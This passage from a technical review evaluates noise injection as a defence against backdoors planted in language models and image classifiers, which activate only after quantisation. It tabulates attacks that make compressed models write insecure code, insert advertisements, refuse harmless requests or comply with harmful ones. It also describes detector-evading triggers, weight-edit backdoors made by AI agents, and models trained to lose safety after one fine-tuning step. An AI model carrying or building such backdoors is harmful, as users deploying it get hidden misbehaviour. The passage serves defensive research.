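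The security figures at σ = 0.01 are the best in the table, but they mean very little. The model's HumanEval score had fallen to 13.8%, and a model that can barely program gives the vulnerability checker little to find.

In 2025, Egashira and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B with k-quants. Each cell shows the percentage of secure code, followed by the HumanEval score in brackets.

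| Model and k-quant | Full precision, no noise | Quantised, no noise | Quantised, σ = 0.0001 | Quantised, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 76.1 (49.6) | 9.1 (44.9) | 18.3 (43.6) | 77.2 (42.4) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 5-bit | 76.0 (49.2) | 6.8 (45.0) | 25.4 (47.4) | 73.6 (44.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 6-bit | 75.2 (49.6) | 9.5 (44.2) | 21.4 (47.9) | 75.2 (44.7) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 2-bit | 100.0 (39.6) | 19.9 (19.8) | 79.7 (21.6) | 75.7 (16.9) |
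| Llama 3.1-8B, 3-bit | 100.0 (39.4) | 13.5 (35.4) | 88.0 (33.5) | 95.4 (33.2) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit | 99.9 (39.1) | 20.0 (36.5) | 84.1 (37.9) | 98.3 (35.0) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 5-bit | 99.7 (39.6) | 17.9 (37.3) | 97.5 (39.0) | 98.1 (36.5) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 6-bit | 100.0 (39.0) | 19.0 (37.8) | 96.6 (39.9) | 97.7 (34.3) |

With σ = 0.01, both models scored zero on HumanEval in every format, while the checker rated their code 100% secure.

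Egashira and colleagues chose 0.001 as the best noise level for Qwen and 0.0001 for Llama, comparing the results with the security of the original models (69.3% for Qwen and 71.5% for Llama). By that standard, the lower level is enough for Llama in all five formats. But the manipulated Llama writes secure code nearly 100% of the time at full precision, while its 4-bit copy with σ = 0.0001 does so only 84.1% of the time. The 4-bit copy probably retains some of the planted behaviour, hidden by the extra security that the cleaning stage taught. Raising the noise to 0.001 closes most of that gap but lowers the HumanEval score by 2.9 points. The 5-bit and 6-bit copies can improve much less at the higher level, and the 2-bit copy gets worse on both security and HumanEval.

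The right noise level depended more on the model than on the format. Egashira and colleagues also tested Qwen under LLM.int8() and NF4, and again 0.0001 was too little and 0.001 was enough. Noise of 0.0001 raised the share of secure code from 3.3% to 28.1% under NF4, and from 5.5% to 23.2% under LLM.int8(). This is surprising because the average rounding interval in this model is ten times as wide under NF4 as under LLM.int8(), so the same noise should have had far less effect under NF4 if interval width determined how much was needed.

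This fits the idea that cleaning leaves many weights right at the edge of their intervals, where even weak noise can push them across. A comparison by Egashira and colleagues also supports it. They ran the attack on Qwen with exact intervals and with the narrower k-quant ranges, which usually stop weights short of the edge. Under NF4, noise of 0.0001 closed 31% of the gap between quantised and full-precision security with exact intervals, compared with 15% with the narrower ranges. Under LLM.int8(), the figures were 21% and 15%. The comparison isn't a proper test because it covers only one model and exact intervals also allow more cleaning overall.

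Yang and colleagues planted insecure code in StarCoder-1B and tried only σ = 0.001, the level that had worked best on Phi-2.

| Format | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantised | Secure code, quantised after noise | HumanEval, quantised | HumanEval, quantised after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 49.0 | 2.7 | 48.4 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| FP4 | 76.8 | 3.4 | 66.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
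| NF4 | 79.7 | 4.7 | 63.9 | 13.9 | 11.3 |

They conclude that noise was not sufficient here. That is fair for the two 4-bit formats, where the rate of secure code stayed 10 and 16 points below that of the full-precision model. Under LLM.int8(), though, noise restored nearly all of the difference. The final rate is still low because the released full-precision model wrote secure code only 49% of the time, and noise can at best make the compressed model behave like it.

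### Advertisements and refusals

Yang and colleagues also tested σ = 0.001 on Gemma-2B, in which they had planted a habit of either inserting an advertisement or refusing harmless requests. The figures under "behaviour" are the percentage of answers that showed the planted behaviour.

| Planted behaviour and format | Behaviour, full precision | Behaviour, quantised | Behaviour, after noise | MMLU, quantised | MMLU, after noise |
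|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, LLM.int8() | 0.07 | 92.9 | 2.73 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| Advertisement, FP4 | 0.07 | 80.4 | 0.07 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Advertisement, NF4 | 0.07 | 89.3 | 0.07 | 38.9 | 30.7 |
| Refusal, LLM.int8() | 1.6 | 25.9 | 7.2 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| Refusal, FP4 | 2.4 | 60.7 | 3.73 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| Refusal, NF4 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 7.07 | 38.8 | 33.5 |

Noise removed the advertisement completely in both 4-bit formats and almost completely at 8 bits. It worked less well against refusals, and the model still refused harmless requests 1.6 to 4.5 times as often as at full precision. An advertisement may be easier to remove because the model has to produce one particular name, whereas it can refuse in many ways and for many plausible reasons. The difference could also come from how the two attacks were trained.

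Other language models gave similar results. With σ = 0.001, Seo and colleagues found each planted behaviour in at most 11% of outputs across four models and three attacks. With σ = 0.0001, one behaviour still appeared in as many as 48% of outputs.

### What the noise cost

Noise damages the weights, but it also replaces the misbehaving model with an approximation of the cleaned one, so comparing the compressed model's scores with and without noise does not measure the damage alone. On HumanEval, the second effect raised Phi-2's score. It probably lowered StarCoder-1B's, which under LLM.int8() was 13.7% when the model was misbehaving, 11.2% after noise, and 11.1% at full precision.

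Testing the noised model at full precision, without compression, shows how the noise alone affects its scores. With σ = 0.001, Phi-2 lost 0.7 points on HumanEval in the tests of Egashira and colleagues. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen's results ranged from a 2.6-point loss to a 1.1-point gain, and Llama lost between 3.0 and 3.7 points. Llama also lost about three points on TruthfulQA. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a change of one or two points on a single model may be chance, but all five Llama releases lost similar amounts. With σ = 0.0001, no Llama release changed by more than half a point on HumanEval.

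These figures agree with the rule that damage grows with the square of the noise. If σ = 0.001 lowers Llama's score by about three points, a tenth as much noise should lower it by about 0.03, which no benchmark would detect. Ten times as much noise, σ = 0.01, should remove far more than Llama's entire score, and Llama did score zero. The classifiers degraded less at that level, with VGG13 and ResNet-18 still identifying about 88 to 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

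The largest loss at σ = 0.001 came from Gemma-2B under NF4. Noise cut the share of answers containing the advertisement from 89.3% to 0.07%, but MMLU fell from 38.9% to 30.7%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. A drop this large is hard to explain by the small increase in rounding error that σ = 0.001 should cause at 4 bits.

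Any method that gets rid of the backdoored model might cause some of that loss. The misbehaving NF4 copy had an unusually high MMLU score, above the full-precision model's 37.6%. When Yang and colleagues applied QVec, which adds no random noise, the score fell to 31.9%, nearly as far as it fell with noise. Ordinary rounding can also hurt this model. In Egashira and colleagues' 2024 tests, a manipulated Gemma-2b with planted advertising dropped from 36.0% to 32.9% under NF4 without noise. In the refusal experiment, however, the noise itself seems to have done damage, because MMLU under NF4 was 33.5% with noise and 39.6% with QVec.

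Noise may also harm a model in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Egashira and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody knew how noise affects a model beyond its test scores, and they wanted this studied before anyone built noise into quantisation software.

### The shape of the trade-off

The table below compares six of the sweeps. For language models, "removed" is the proportion by which noise narrowed the gap in secure code between the quantised and full-precision models. For classifiers, it is the proportion by which noise reduced the trigger's success rate. The number after it is the change, in points, in the compressed model's HumanEval score (for language models) or accuracy (for classifiers).

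| Model and format | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, LLM.int8() | 18% removed, +3.4 | 99% removed, +4.2 | −29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit k-quant | 14% removed, −1.3 | all removed, −2.5 | −44.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit k-quant | 80% removed, +1.4 | 98% removed, −1.5 | −36.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 92% removed, −0.3 | 93% removed, −0.3 | 56% removed, −4.9 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 12% removed, 0.0 | 60% removed, 0.0 | 82% removed, −3.8 |
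| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet, 4-bit | none removed, +0.1 | 74% removed, −5.1 | 90% removed, −31.3 |

The last column gives no share for language models because a security rate means little once a model can hardly write code.

In all six cases, as noise increases, the planted behaviour breaks down before the model's ability collapses. For the three language models, some noise level removes nearly all of the behaviour while lowering scores by a few points at most. None of the levels tested does this for the 4-bit classifiers. At σ = 0.001, VGG13 keeps its accuracy, but two-fifths of its backdoor remains. MobileNetV2 is already losing accuracy when its trigger still works on a quarter of images.

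The safe range is also narrow. For the language models, the noise level that ruins the model is at most a hundred times the level that works, and for Phi-2 and Qwen it is only ten times. The exact width is unclear because these tests tried only three levels, each ten times the last. Better settings may exist between 0.0001 and 0.001, but nobody has measured them. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a language model could go through the same rebound as Ma and colleagues' classifiers, and these tests would have missed it.

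## How can a user choose the noise level and check that it worked?

Researchers tried several noise levels on behaviours they had planted themselves and found that σ = 0.001 usually works. A user who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can measure only how much ability the model loses, by running a benchmark such as MMLU with and without noise. Because this test shows the damage from noise but not whether the defence worked, a careful user is tempted to add too little.

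Seo and colleagues argue that choosing the noise level requires feedback from attacks, and they consider this a drawback of the method. Their experiments are detailed enough to check whether a user could choose the level without that feedback.

### Copying a level that worked before

Seo and colleagues planted three behaviours in four language models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Once compressed, the models mentioned McDonald's, refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. The team used three attacks: the three-stage method of Egashira and colleagues, the contrastive training of Song and colleagues, and Q-Misalign, which Dong, Li and Guo published in 2025. With three compression formats, this made 108 combinations of model, behaviour, attack and format. The team excluded one because the full-precision model already complied with two-thirds of harmful requests.

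The table shows how often the most persistent behaviour in each model appeared, as a percentage of outputs averaged over the formats, and the average change in MMLU compared with the compressed model without noise.

| Model | Highest rate, no noise | Highest rate, σ = 0.0001 | Highest rate, σ = 0.001 | MMLU change, σ = 0.0001 | MMLU change, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.56 | 47.56 | 10.89 | +0.48 | −0.38 |
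| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.22 | 33.11 | 3.55 | +1.09 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.00 | 43.33 | 5.55 | +1.74 | −2.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.11 | 6.66 | 1.33 | +2.74 | +0.72 |

Each model has nine such averages, one for each pairing of attack and behaviour. Of the 36 averages across the four models, two exceed 5% at σ = 0.001, compared with eleven at σ = 0.0001. A user who copied 0.001 from the 2024 paper would have done well on all four models without any feedback. Researchers needed attacks to find this level, but a user can reuse it without them, at least while new attacks resemble the old ones.

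One case was much worse than the averages suggest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B under LLM.int8(), contrastive training made the compressed model refuse 54.67% of harmless requests. Noise of σ = 0.001 lowered this only to 29.33%, and σ = 0.0001 raised it to 84%. Under FP4, the same attack caused only 1.33% refusals without noise, but 29.33% with σ = 0.0001. The randomness of the noise probably didn't cause these increases, since a method that partly repairs the rounding error without adding noise raised the FP4 rate to 81.33%. A model partway between the misbehaving version and the cleaned one may refuse more than either. So a little noise can make the behaviour more common. In the other 106 cases, σ = 0.001 left the behaviour in at most 7.33% of outputs.

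Even a result of 0% is uncertain, because each case used 150 prompts. A behaviour that appears in 2% of outputs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 150 tries.

It is also unclear how well the fixed noise level of 0.001 would work on other models. Interval widths can differ by almost a factor of two between models, but this seems tolerable because 0.001 has worked so widely. However, the largest model in the sweeps described so far has eight billion weights, and Egashira and colleagues left out models of around 70 billion because they lacked the computing power.

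### Letting lost ability set the limit

A user could set a budget for how much ability to give up and add as much noise as it allows, instead of copying a level. The next table applies this rule to the 72 cases in which Seo and colleagues compressed a model to 4 bits, using the three noise levels they tested. The budget is the largest acceptable drop in MMLU compared with the compressed model without noise.

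| Rule | Highest rate of planted behaviour left | Cases where no level fits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Always σ = 0.0001 | 57.33% | – |
| Always σ = 0.001 | 7.33% | – |
| Budget of 1 point | 57.33% | 9 |
| Budget of 2 points | 36.67% | 5 |
| Budget of 3 points | 9.33% | 3 |

If the user allows a three-point drop in MMLU, the rule does about as well as a fixed σ of 0.001. With a limit of one or two points, it can fail badly. In one FP4 copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise of 0.001 cuts compliance with harmful requests from 98% to zero and lowers MMLU by 1.1 points. Noise of 0.0001 lowers MMLU by 0.5 points but leaves compliance at 57.33%. A user with a one-point limit would choose the weaker noise and have no sign that the defence had failed. The user also couldn't tell from their own model that three points is the right limit, because only the attack results show that.

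The rule also uses a poor baseline, because a planted behaviour can change the compressed model's score. One attack on Gemma-2-2B made its NF4 copy refuse everything and score 27.4% on MMLU, little better than guessing. Noise of 0.001 raised the score to 49.5%. Noise of 0.01 broke the model, but its score of 26.7% is only 0.7 points below the baseline, so a user following the rule would choose that noise level.

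A user can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the damage from noise. In another NF4 copy of Gemma-2-2B, with a planted advertisement, noise of 0.001 removed the advertisement but lowered the MMLU score from 51.0% to 33.2%. The released model scored only 37.5% at full precision, so most of the drop is not damage from the noise.

Testing the noise at full precision, before compression, avoids both mistakes. Even a user who knows nothing about an attack can then reject a noise level that does too much damage.

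The choice of benchmark also matters, because a user who checks only TruthfulQA could mistake damage for an improvement. With σ = 0.01, MMLU scores fell to between 22.9% and 26.9%, about the level of guessing, in all of these experiments. But one Qwen2.5-1.5B release scored higher on TruthfulQA after noise had destroyed the model (49.4%) than it did at full precision (41.1%) or after compression to 8 bits (34.0%).

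### Scaling the noise to the rounding intervals

In the simple theory of noise and rounding, the effect depends on the ratio of the noise's standard deviation, σ, to the width of the rounding interval, Δ. This suggests that a user should measure Δ in each block of weights and set σ to a fixed fraction of it, so that blocks with larger weights get more noise. In theory, σ = 0.4Δ removes about 96% of the main component of the rounding error. For Qwen2.5-3B, σ would then be roughly 0.0003 under LLM.int8() and 0.0028 under NF4.

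Egashira and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Seo and colleagues all compared fixed noise levels, so their experiments do not test this rule directly. The results for different formats give some reason to doubt it. As in the earlier tests on Qwen2.5-3B, noise of 0.0001 worked no better under LLM.int8() than under NF4, despite the much narrower intervals. In the experiments of Seo and colleagues, it left the planted behaviour in an average of 7.9% of outputs under LLM.int8(), 7.3% under FP4 and 3.8% under NF4. (These averages omit the harmful-compliance attack on Gemma-2-2B that had failed at 8 bits.)

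If noise works mainly on weights that the publisher's cleaning left near the edge of an interval, the right amount depends on how far cleaning moved them, which the user can't see. Scaling the noise by interval width could also damage the model more than necessary. Damage grows roughly with the square of σ, so noise of 0.0028 should do about eight times as much damage as noise of 0.001, which already worked under NF4.

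Scaling the noise may still help within a single format, because blocks with small weights would receive less of it. But the publisher would still have some influence over the noise, because one oversized weight widens every interval in its block.

### Does the result depend on luck?

Each user draws different random numbers, so two users who apply the same σ to the same download get different models. In theory the two models should behave much alike, because the effects of billions of independent changes mostly cancel. Seo and colleagues report only one figure per case, so we can't tell from their results how much the figure varies between draws.

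The average loss of 0.5 points shown above for Qwen2.5-3B is due to one result. With noise of 0.001 and compression to FP4, eight of the nine manipulated versions scored between 54.8% and 61.1% on MMLU, but the ninth scored 31.7%, down from 59.9% without noise. Excluding that result, the model's overall average change is a gain of about 0.6 points.

The collapse could be an unlucky draw, something peculiar to that version, or a mistake in the run. Repeating the run with fresh random numbers would tell these apart. A user who sees a similar collapse should do the same, which takes little compute because it needs no training. More draws would also show whether the persistent 29.33% refusal rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B varies.

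### The cost to clean models, and harms that benchmarks miss

Most downloaded models presumably contain no backdoor, but a user who adds noise to every model accepts any loss of accuracy in the clean ones too. Seo and colleagues measured the effect on clean versions of their four models but did not state the noise level they used. Averaged over the three formats, MMLU rose by less than 0.2 points in both Qwen models and fell by 1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 2.4 in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma also lost 2.4 points on TruthfulQA. These losses are modest if a backdoor is a real possibility, but Gemma's is larger than the 0.6 points it loses from ordinary 4-bit NF4 rounding.

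Benchmarks may not reveal all the damage that noise does to a model, since they can miss even deliberate sabotage. Egashira and colleagues planted advertising in Phi-3-mini, a small safety-trained model. Compressing it to 8 bits raised the share of answers mentioning McDonald's from 0.27% to 72.3%, while its MMLU score fell by 0.9 points and its TruthfulQA score rose by 0.6.

Noise may have done some damage of this hidden kind to Gemma-2-2B. After the Q-Misalign attack, the full-precision model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests. The compressed model complied with 1.6% after noise of 0.0001, but with 5.6% after noise of 0.001. These last two rates are about 7 and 25 replies out of 450, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The stronger noise may have damaged the model's ordinary safety training, or it may have disrupted the publisher's cleaning and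 restored some of the planted behaviour, like the rebound Ma and colleagues saw in image classifiers. Measuring harmful compliance in a clean Gemma with the same noise would help to separate these explanations, but Seo and colleagues measured only MMLU and TruthfulQA on their clean models.

### Testing the compressed model

Egashira and colleagues advised users in 2024 to evaluate a quantised model carefully before relying on it. They also wanted sites such as Hugging Face to use automated tools to test how shared models behave after quantisation, and to ask developers to report this behaviour. They wrote that these sites did no thorough testing of this kind at the time. A site could test the common formats once for everyone, which would take far less work than having each user test them. The results would not fully cover a copy to which a user has added private noise, but the site could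 also test and publish a noisy compressed version.

The number of outputs a tester needs to examine depends on how often the behaviour appears. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, about 42 outputs are enough if it appears in 7% of them, but about 300 are needed if it appears in 1%. This assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour, which is harder for a subtle flaw in a program than for an advertisement. A behaviour that needs a rare trigger may never appear during testing.

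A user who doesn't know what to look for can at least give the same prompts to the full-precision and compressed models and compare the answers. The compressed model might refuse more often, keep repeating a name, or write code that triggers more warnings from a code checker. Ordinary rounding also changes answers, so the user has to judge which differences are suspicious.

Differences inside the model might help with this. Seo and colleagues fed identical inputs to the full-precision and compressed versions of each layer and recorded how the outputs differed. The strongest single pattern in these differences accounted for 16% to 25% of their total squared size in three clean models, and 32% to 40% in manipulated versions of the same models. A threshold between those ranges would have separated the clean models from the manipulated ones, but six models are too few to set one, and the team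 used the measurement to understand attacks rather than to detect them.

### Why backdoor detectors are a weak check

Ma and colleagues tested four automatic detectors for image classifiers on their attack: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS and MNTD. Neural Cleanse flagged only four of nine compressed classifiers. STRIP makes many heavily altered copies of an image and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, since a trigger tends to determine the answer regardless of the rest of the image. It separated triggered images from ordinary ones after compression. ABS and MNTD missed the backdoor, even though it was simple. MNTD uses the model's raw output scores, and compression to 8 bits changes their range.

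The team then made the trigger work only on images from certain classes. In a compressed ResNet18, this source-specific backdoor succeeded on 97.5% of the images it targeted, and all four detectors missed it. Neural Cleanse gave the model an anomaly score of 0.96, where a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD also missed the backdoor in the full-precision model from the first stage of the attack, where it was fully active, so compression was not the main obstacle. The detectors are designed to find triggers that work on any image, and a publisher who knows this can choose a source-specific trigger instead.

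*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five detectors on an ordinary backdoor that works both before and after compression. Running each detector on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of German traffic signs gave ten tests at each precision. The detectors found the backdoor in two tests at full precision (both with Neural Cleanse), none at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. The trigger still worked on more than 99% of images at 8 bits.

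The 8-bit result may make the problem look worse than it is. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and a class that needs an unusually small change is suspect. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the attacker's class needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the search returned 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding distorting the search. But getting the same value for all ten classes suggests that the search had stopped working altogether, perhaps because PyTorch's 8-bit layers do not normally pass back the gradients the search needs.

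If so, users could convert the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers before running the detector. This keeps the rounding errors but lets the software compute gradients again. Pandey and Ye in effect did this for their 4-bit models, and Neural Cleanse again found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier but failed on the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before compression. That suits the ordinary backdoor they studied, but not one that appears only after compression. A user worried about both kinds needs to scan the model before and after compression. These detectors also look for image triggers, so they are little help in checking whether a language model writes insecure code.

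### What a passed test is worth after another change

A test covers only the weights it was run on. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of questioning a model can guarantee how it will behave after even one more training step. Their proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. It returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so a user can't tell the two versions apart from their outputs. A training step then lowers the output for an input of 1 by reducing each weight by 0.01 times the other. Weights of 1 and 1 both become 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98. Weights of 10 and 0.1 become 9.999 and 0, and the output falls to 0.

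Bakman and colleagues also built such models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to behave well until someone updated it on 32 harmless examples. Before the update, an automated judge rated 95.4% of its replies to harmful requests as safe. After one training step, that fell to 8.5%. The same update took an ordinary Llama from 97.5% to 97.3%. The effect was fairly specific to the examples used, since an update on mathematics problems left the trained model at 92.3%. They do not claim that models become this fragile without deliberate training, and they accept that a sufficiently broad test might expose the models they built.

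Their theorem is about training steps, but the tiny model shows why the concern extends to noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 typically changes its output by about 0.014 when the weights are 1 and 1, and by about 0.1 when they are 10 and 0.1. Testing the full-precision model's answers therefore can't establish how it will respond to noise or rounding.

This is a reason to test last, after adding the noise and compressing. If the user doesn't change the weights after that, they are running the same model that passed, so the theorem doesn't undermine the test result. The test no longer covers the compressed model if the user later fine-tunes it.

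## Which manipulations survive the noise?

Noise works best when the publisher's cleaning has left many weights close to a rounding boundary. In experiments it failed, wholly or partly, against very large weights that distort the rounding, against an older attack on image classifiers, and on a language model that already misbehaved at full precision. Judging by how the manipulations work, it should also fail against behaviours that appear only after pruning, and it may fail against those that arrive in a separately downloaded add-on.

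### Very large weights

The attack in *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) uses weights so large that they widen their block's rounding intervals and make other weights in the block round to zero. If the 0.80 in the earlier toy block (0.80, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.05) were 8.0, the interval around zero would run from −2 to 2, and the other three weights would all become zero.

As Seo and colleagues describe the attack, one part of the network, which contains the very large weights, suppresses a harmful behaviour that the rest has learned. Compression sets most of that part's other weights to zero, which removes the suppression and lets the behaviour appear.

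Ordinary noise is tiny compared with the rounding intervals that a large planted weight can create. In Qwen2.5-3B under LLM.int8(), a planted weight that raised a block's scale a hundredfold would widen the block's intervals from about 0.00068 to 0.068, and every weight in the block smaller in magnitude than 0.034 would round to zero. With σ = 0.001, a weight of 0.02 would be 14 standard deviations from the nearest boundary. Adding noise to the planted weight would hardly move the boundaries either.

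Adding more noise would not solve the problem. Removing most of the systematic rounding error requires a σ of about 0.4 times the interval width, or 0.027 in this example, which is almost three times the level at which language models stopped writing working code. Adding that much noise only to the affected blocks would swamp most of their weights, including those that suppress the behaviour.

Seo and colleagues tested noise with σ = 0.001 against this attack on three models, each with a different planted behaviour. In one of the nine combinations of model and format, the attack failed without any defence. For the other eight, the table gives the percentage of outputs that showed the planted behaviour and the change in MMLU that the noise caused.

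| Model and behaviour | Format | Quantised | Quantised after noise | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, advertisement | LLM.int8() | 96.00 | 78.67 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, advertisement | NF4 | 74.67 | 51.33 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | LLM.int8() | 60.00 | 56.67 | −2.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | NF4 | 50.00 | 42.67 | −1.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | FP4 | 52.00 | 26.67 | −2.91 |
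| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | LLM.int8() | 71.33 | 72.67 | −0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | NF4 | 66.00 | 69.33 | −1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | FP4 | 75.33 | 71.33 | −0.87 |

On average, noise lowered the rate from 68.17% to 58.67%. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so changes of a few points may be chance, and the three results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with no effect. The advertisement in Qwen2.5-3B and the FP4 refusals in Llama became clearly less common, though it is unclear why. The noise can't have restored the suppression, so it may have damaged the planted behaviour, which sits in the rest of the network. Even in these cases, the behaviour still appeared in between a quarter and four-fifths of outputs.

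At the same noise level, earlier attacks on similar models had appeared in at most 11% of outputs. A user who relied on that record would have little warning, because none of the three models showed its planted behaviour in any test output before compression. The 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 71.57% on MMLU at full precision and 71.49% at 8 bits, but at 8 bits it complied with 71% of harmful requests.

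Zhan and colleagues report that the attack also has high success rates against GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error; AWQ, which uses sample inputs to protect the weights that matter most; and the I-quants, another family of formats for GGUF files. A cautious user might otherwise have switched to an elaborate format such as GPTQ, because the earlier method of Egashira and colleagues struggled against those. Seo and colleagues measured noise only under the three simpler formats, but the argument about interval width applies wherever one large weight makes the others round to zero.

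### Classifiers trained for both goals at once

Yang and colleagues also tested noise against Qu-ANTI-zation, the 2021 attack in which Hong and colleagues trained classifiers for both goals at once. The table shows the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor worked, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Classifier and images | Bits | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
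|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 96.6 (88.4) | 96.2 (88.4) | 46.9 (91.5) | 73.9 (81.3) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98.2 (90.2) | 98.2 (90.7) | 65.3 (92.2) | 25.6 (92.2) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98.7 (86.4) | 98.8 (86.2) | 98.4 (86.6) | 34.6 (66.2) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.7 (58.8) | 98.8 (58.9) | 4.9 (59.2) | 96.3 (3.3) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 97.5 (46.8) | 89.4 (47.7) | 54.7 (46.8) | 99.4 (0.8) |
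| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.6 (87.4) | 95.8 (87.8) | 77.1 (88.5) | 74.7 (82.6) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.5 (92.7) | 97.2 (93.1) | 96.6 (92.9) | 97.3 (84.7) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.9 (67.9) | 97.9 (68.9) | 93.3 (71.1) | 98.2 (17.0) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 99.0 (57.1) | 99.5 (56.9) | 99.2 (55.4) | 83.2 (14.1) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 90.2 (18.6) | 90.9 (18.6) | 97.1 (14.9) | 31.3 (3.1) |

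At 4 bits, no noise level gave a usable defence. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked on 97.3% of images at σ = 0.01, even though that much noise lowered accuracy by eight points. At 8 bits the results were erratic, with noise at σ = 0.001 nearly removing the backdoor from one classifier and having no effect on another.

Noise with σ = 0.001 left the trigger working on an average of 54% of images at 8 bits and 93% at 4 bits across the five classifiers. With the three-stage attack on the same kinds of classifier, the averages were 11% and 47%.

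Some of the high attack success rates at σ = 0.01 do not show that a backdoor survived. MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet correctly classified only 0.8% of ordinary images at 8 bits, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. A classifier that assigns nearly every image to the attacker's class will have an attack success rate close to 100%, even if the trigger has no effect.

The two attacks differ most under the weakest noise. On the three CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8 bits, σ = 0.0001 cut the three-stage backdoor's success rate to between 8% and 19% but left that of Hong and colleagues' backdoor at 96% to 99%. Noise this weak matters only if many weights lie very close to a rounding boundary. The cleaning stage of the three-stage attack moves weights there, while Hong and colleagues' joint training has no step that would. This is the best evidence so far that weights gathered near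 boundaries explain much of the noise's success, though the two attacks also produce different weights, and the rounding may have differed too.

Without those weights at the edges, the result should depend on σ/Δ, the noise level relative to the interval width. According to Yang and colleagues, the original attack uses one scale for a whole layer, so one weight sets the interval width for thousands of others. If that weight is 0.5, the intervals are about 0.004 wide at 8 bits and 0.07 wide at 4 bits. Noise of σ = 0.001 would then leave about 28% of the main component of the rounding error at 8 bits and more than 99% at 4 bits. Even σ = 0.01, which already harms the classifiers, would leave about two-thirds at 4 bits. The 0.5 is an assumption, but any similar value gives the same contrast.

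The original attack also rounds activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Noise in the weights doesn't prevent this second rounding, so any part of the backdoor that depends on it should survive. The experiments don't show how large that part is.

### Models that already misbehave at full precision

Since noise can at best make a compressed model behave like the released one, it can't help when the released one already misbehaves.

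One measured example is the Gemma-2-2B release that Seo and colleagues left out of their averages because it already complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. After compression to 8 bits, it complied with 71.33% with noise of σ = 0.0001 and 80.00% with noise of σ = 0.001. The result fits the argument, but the model was poor to begin with, and its MMLU score after noise was about 25%, no better than guessing.

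In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 put backdoors in more capable models, which answer questions about images. The agents edited the weights directly, without training, and changed as few as three in a million. Adding a pattern too faint to notice then made content-moderation models call 93% to 100% of harmful images safe, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

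These backdoors work before any compression, so noise has no hidden rounding effect to undo. Noise could remove them only by damaging the edited weights, which seems unlikely at σ = 0.001. Such a small number of weights can control an answer only if the edits are large or affect very sensitive parts of the network, and independent noise would mostly cancel out in either case. This is only a prediction. Inspecting the weights may be more useful than adding noise. In experiments by Dabholkar and colleagues, an AI agent that inspected the weights without running the models flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

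### Behaviour that appears only after pruning

Pruning ranks the weights by importance and has no rounding intervals. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that a publisher can exploit this ranking in language models. The publisher puts the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep, and the adjustments that hide it in a few weights that pruning will probably remove.

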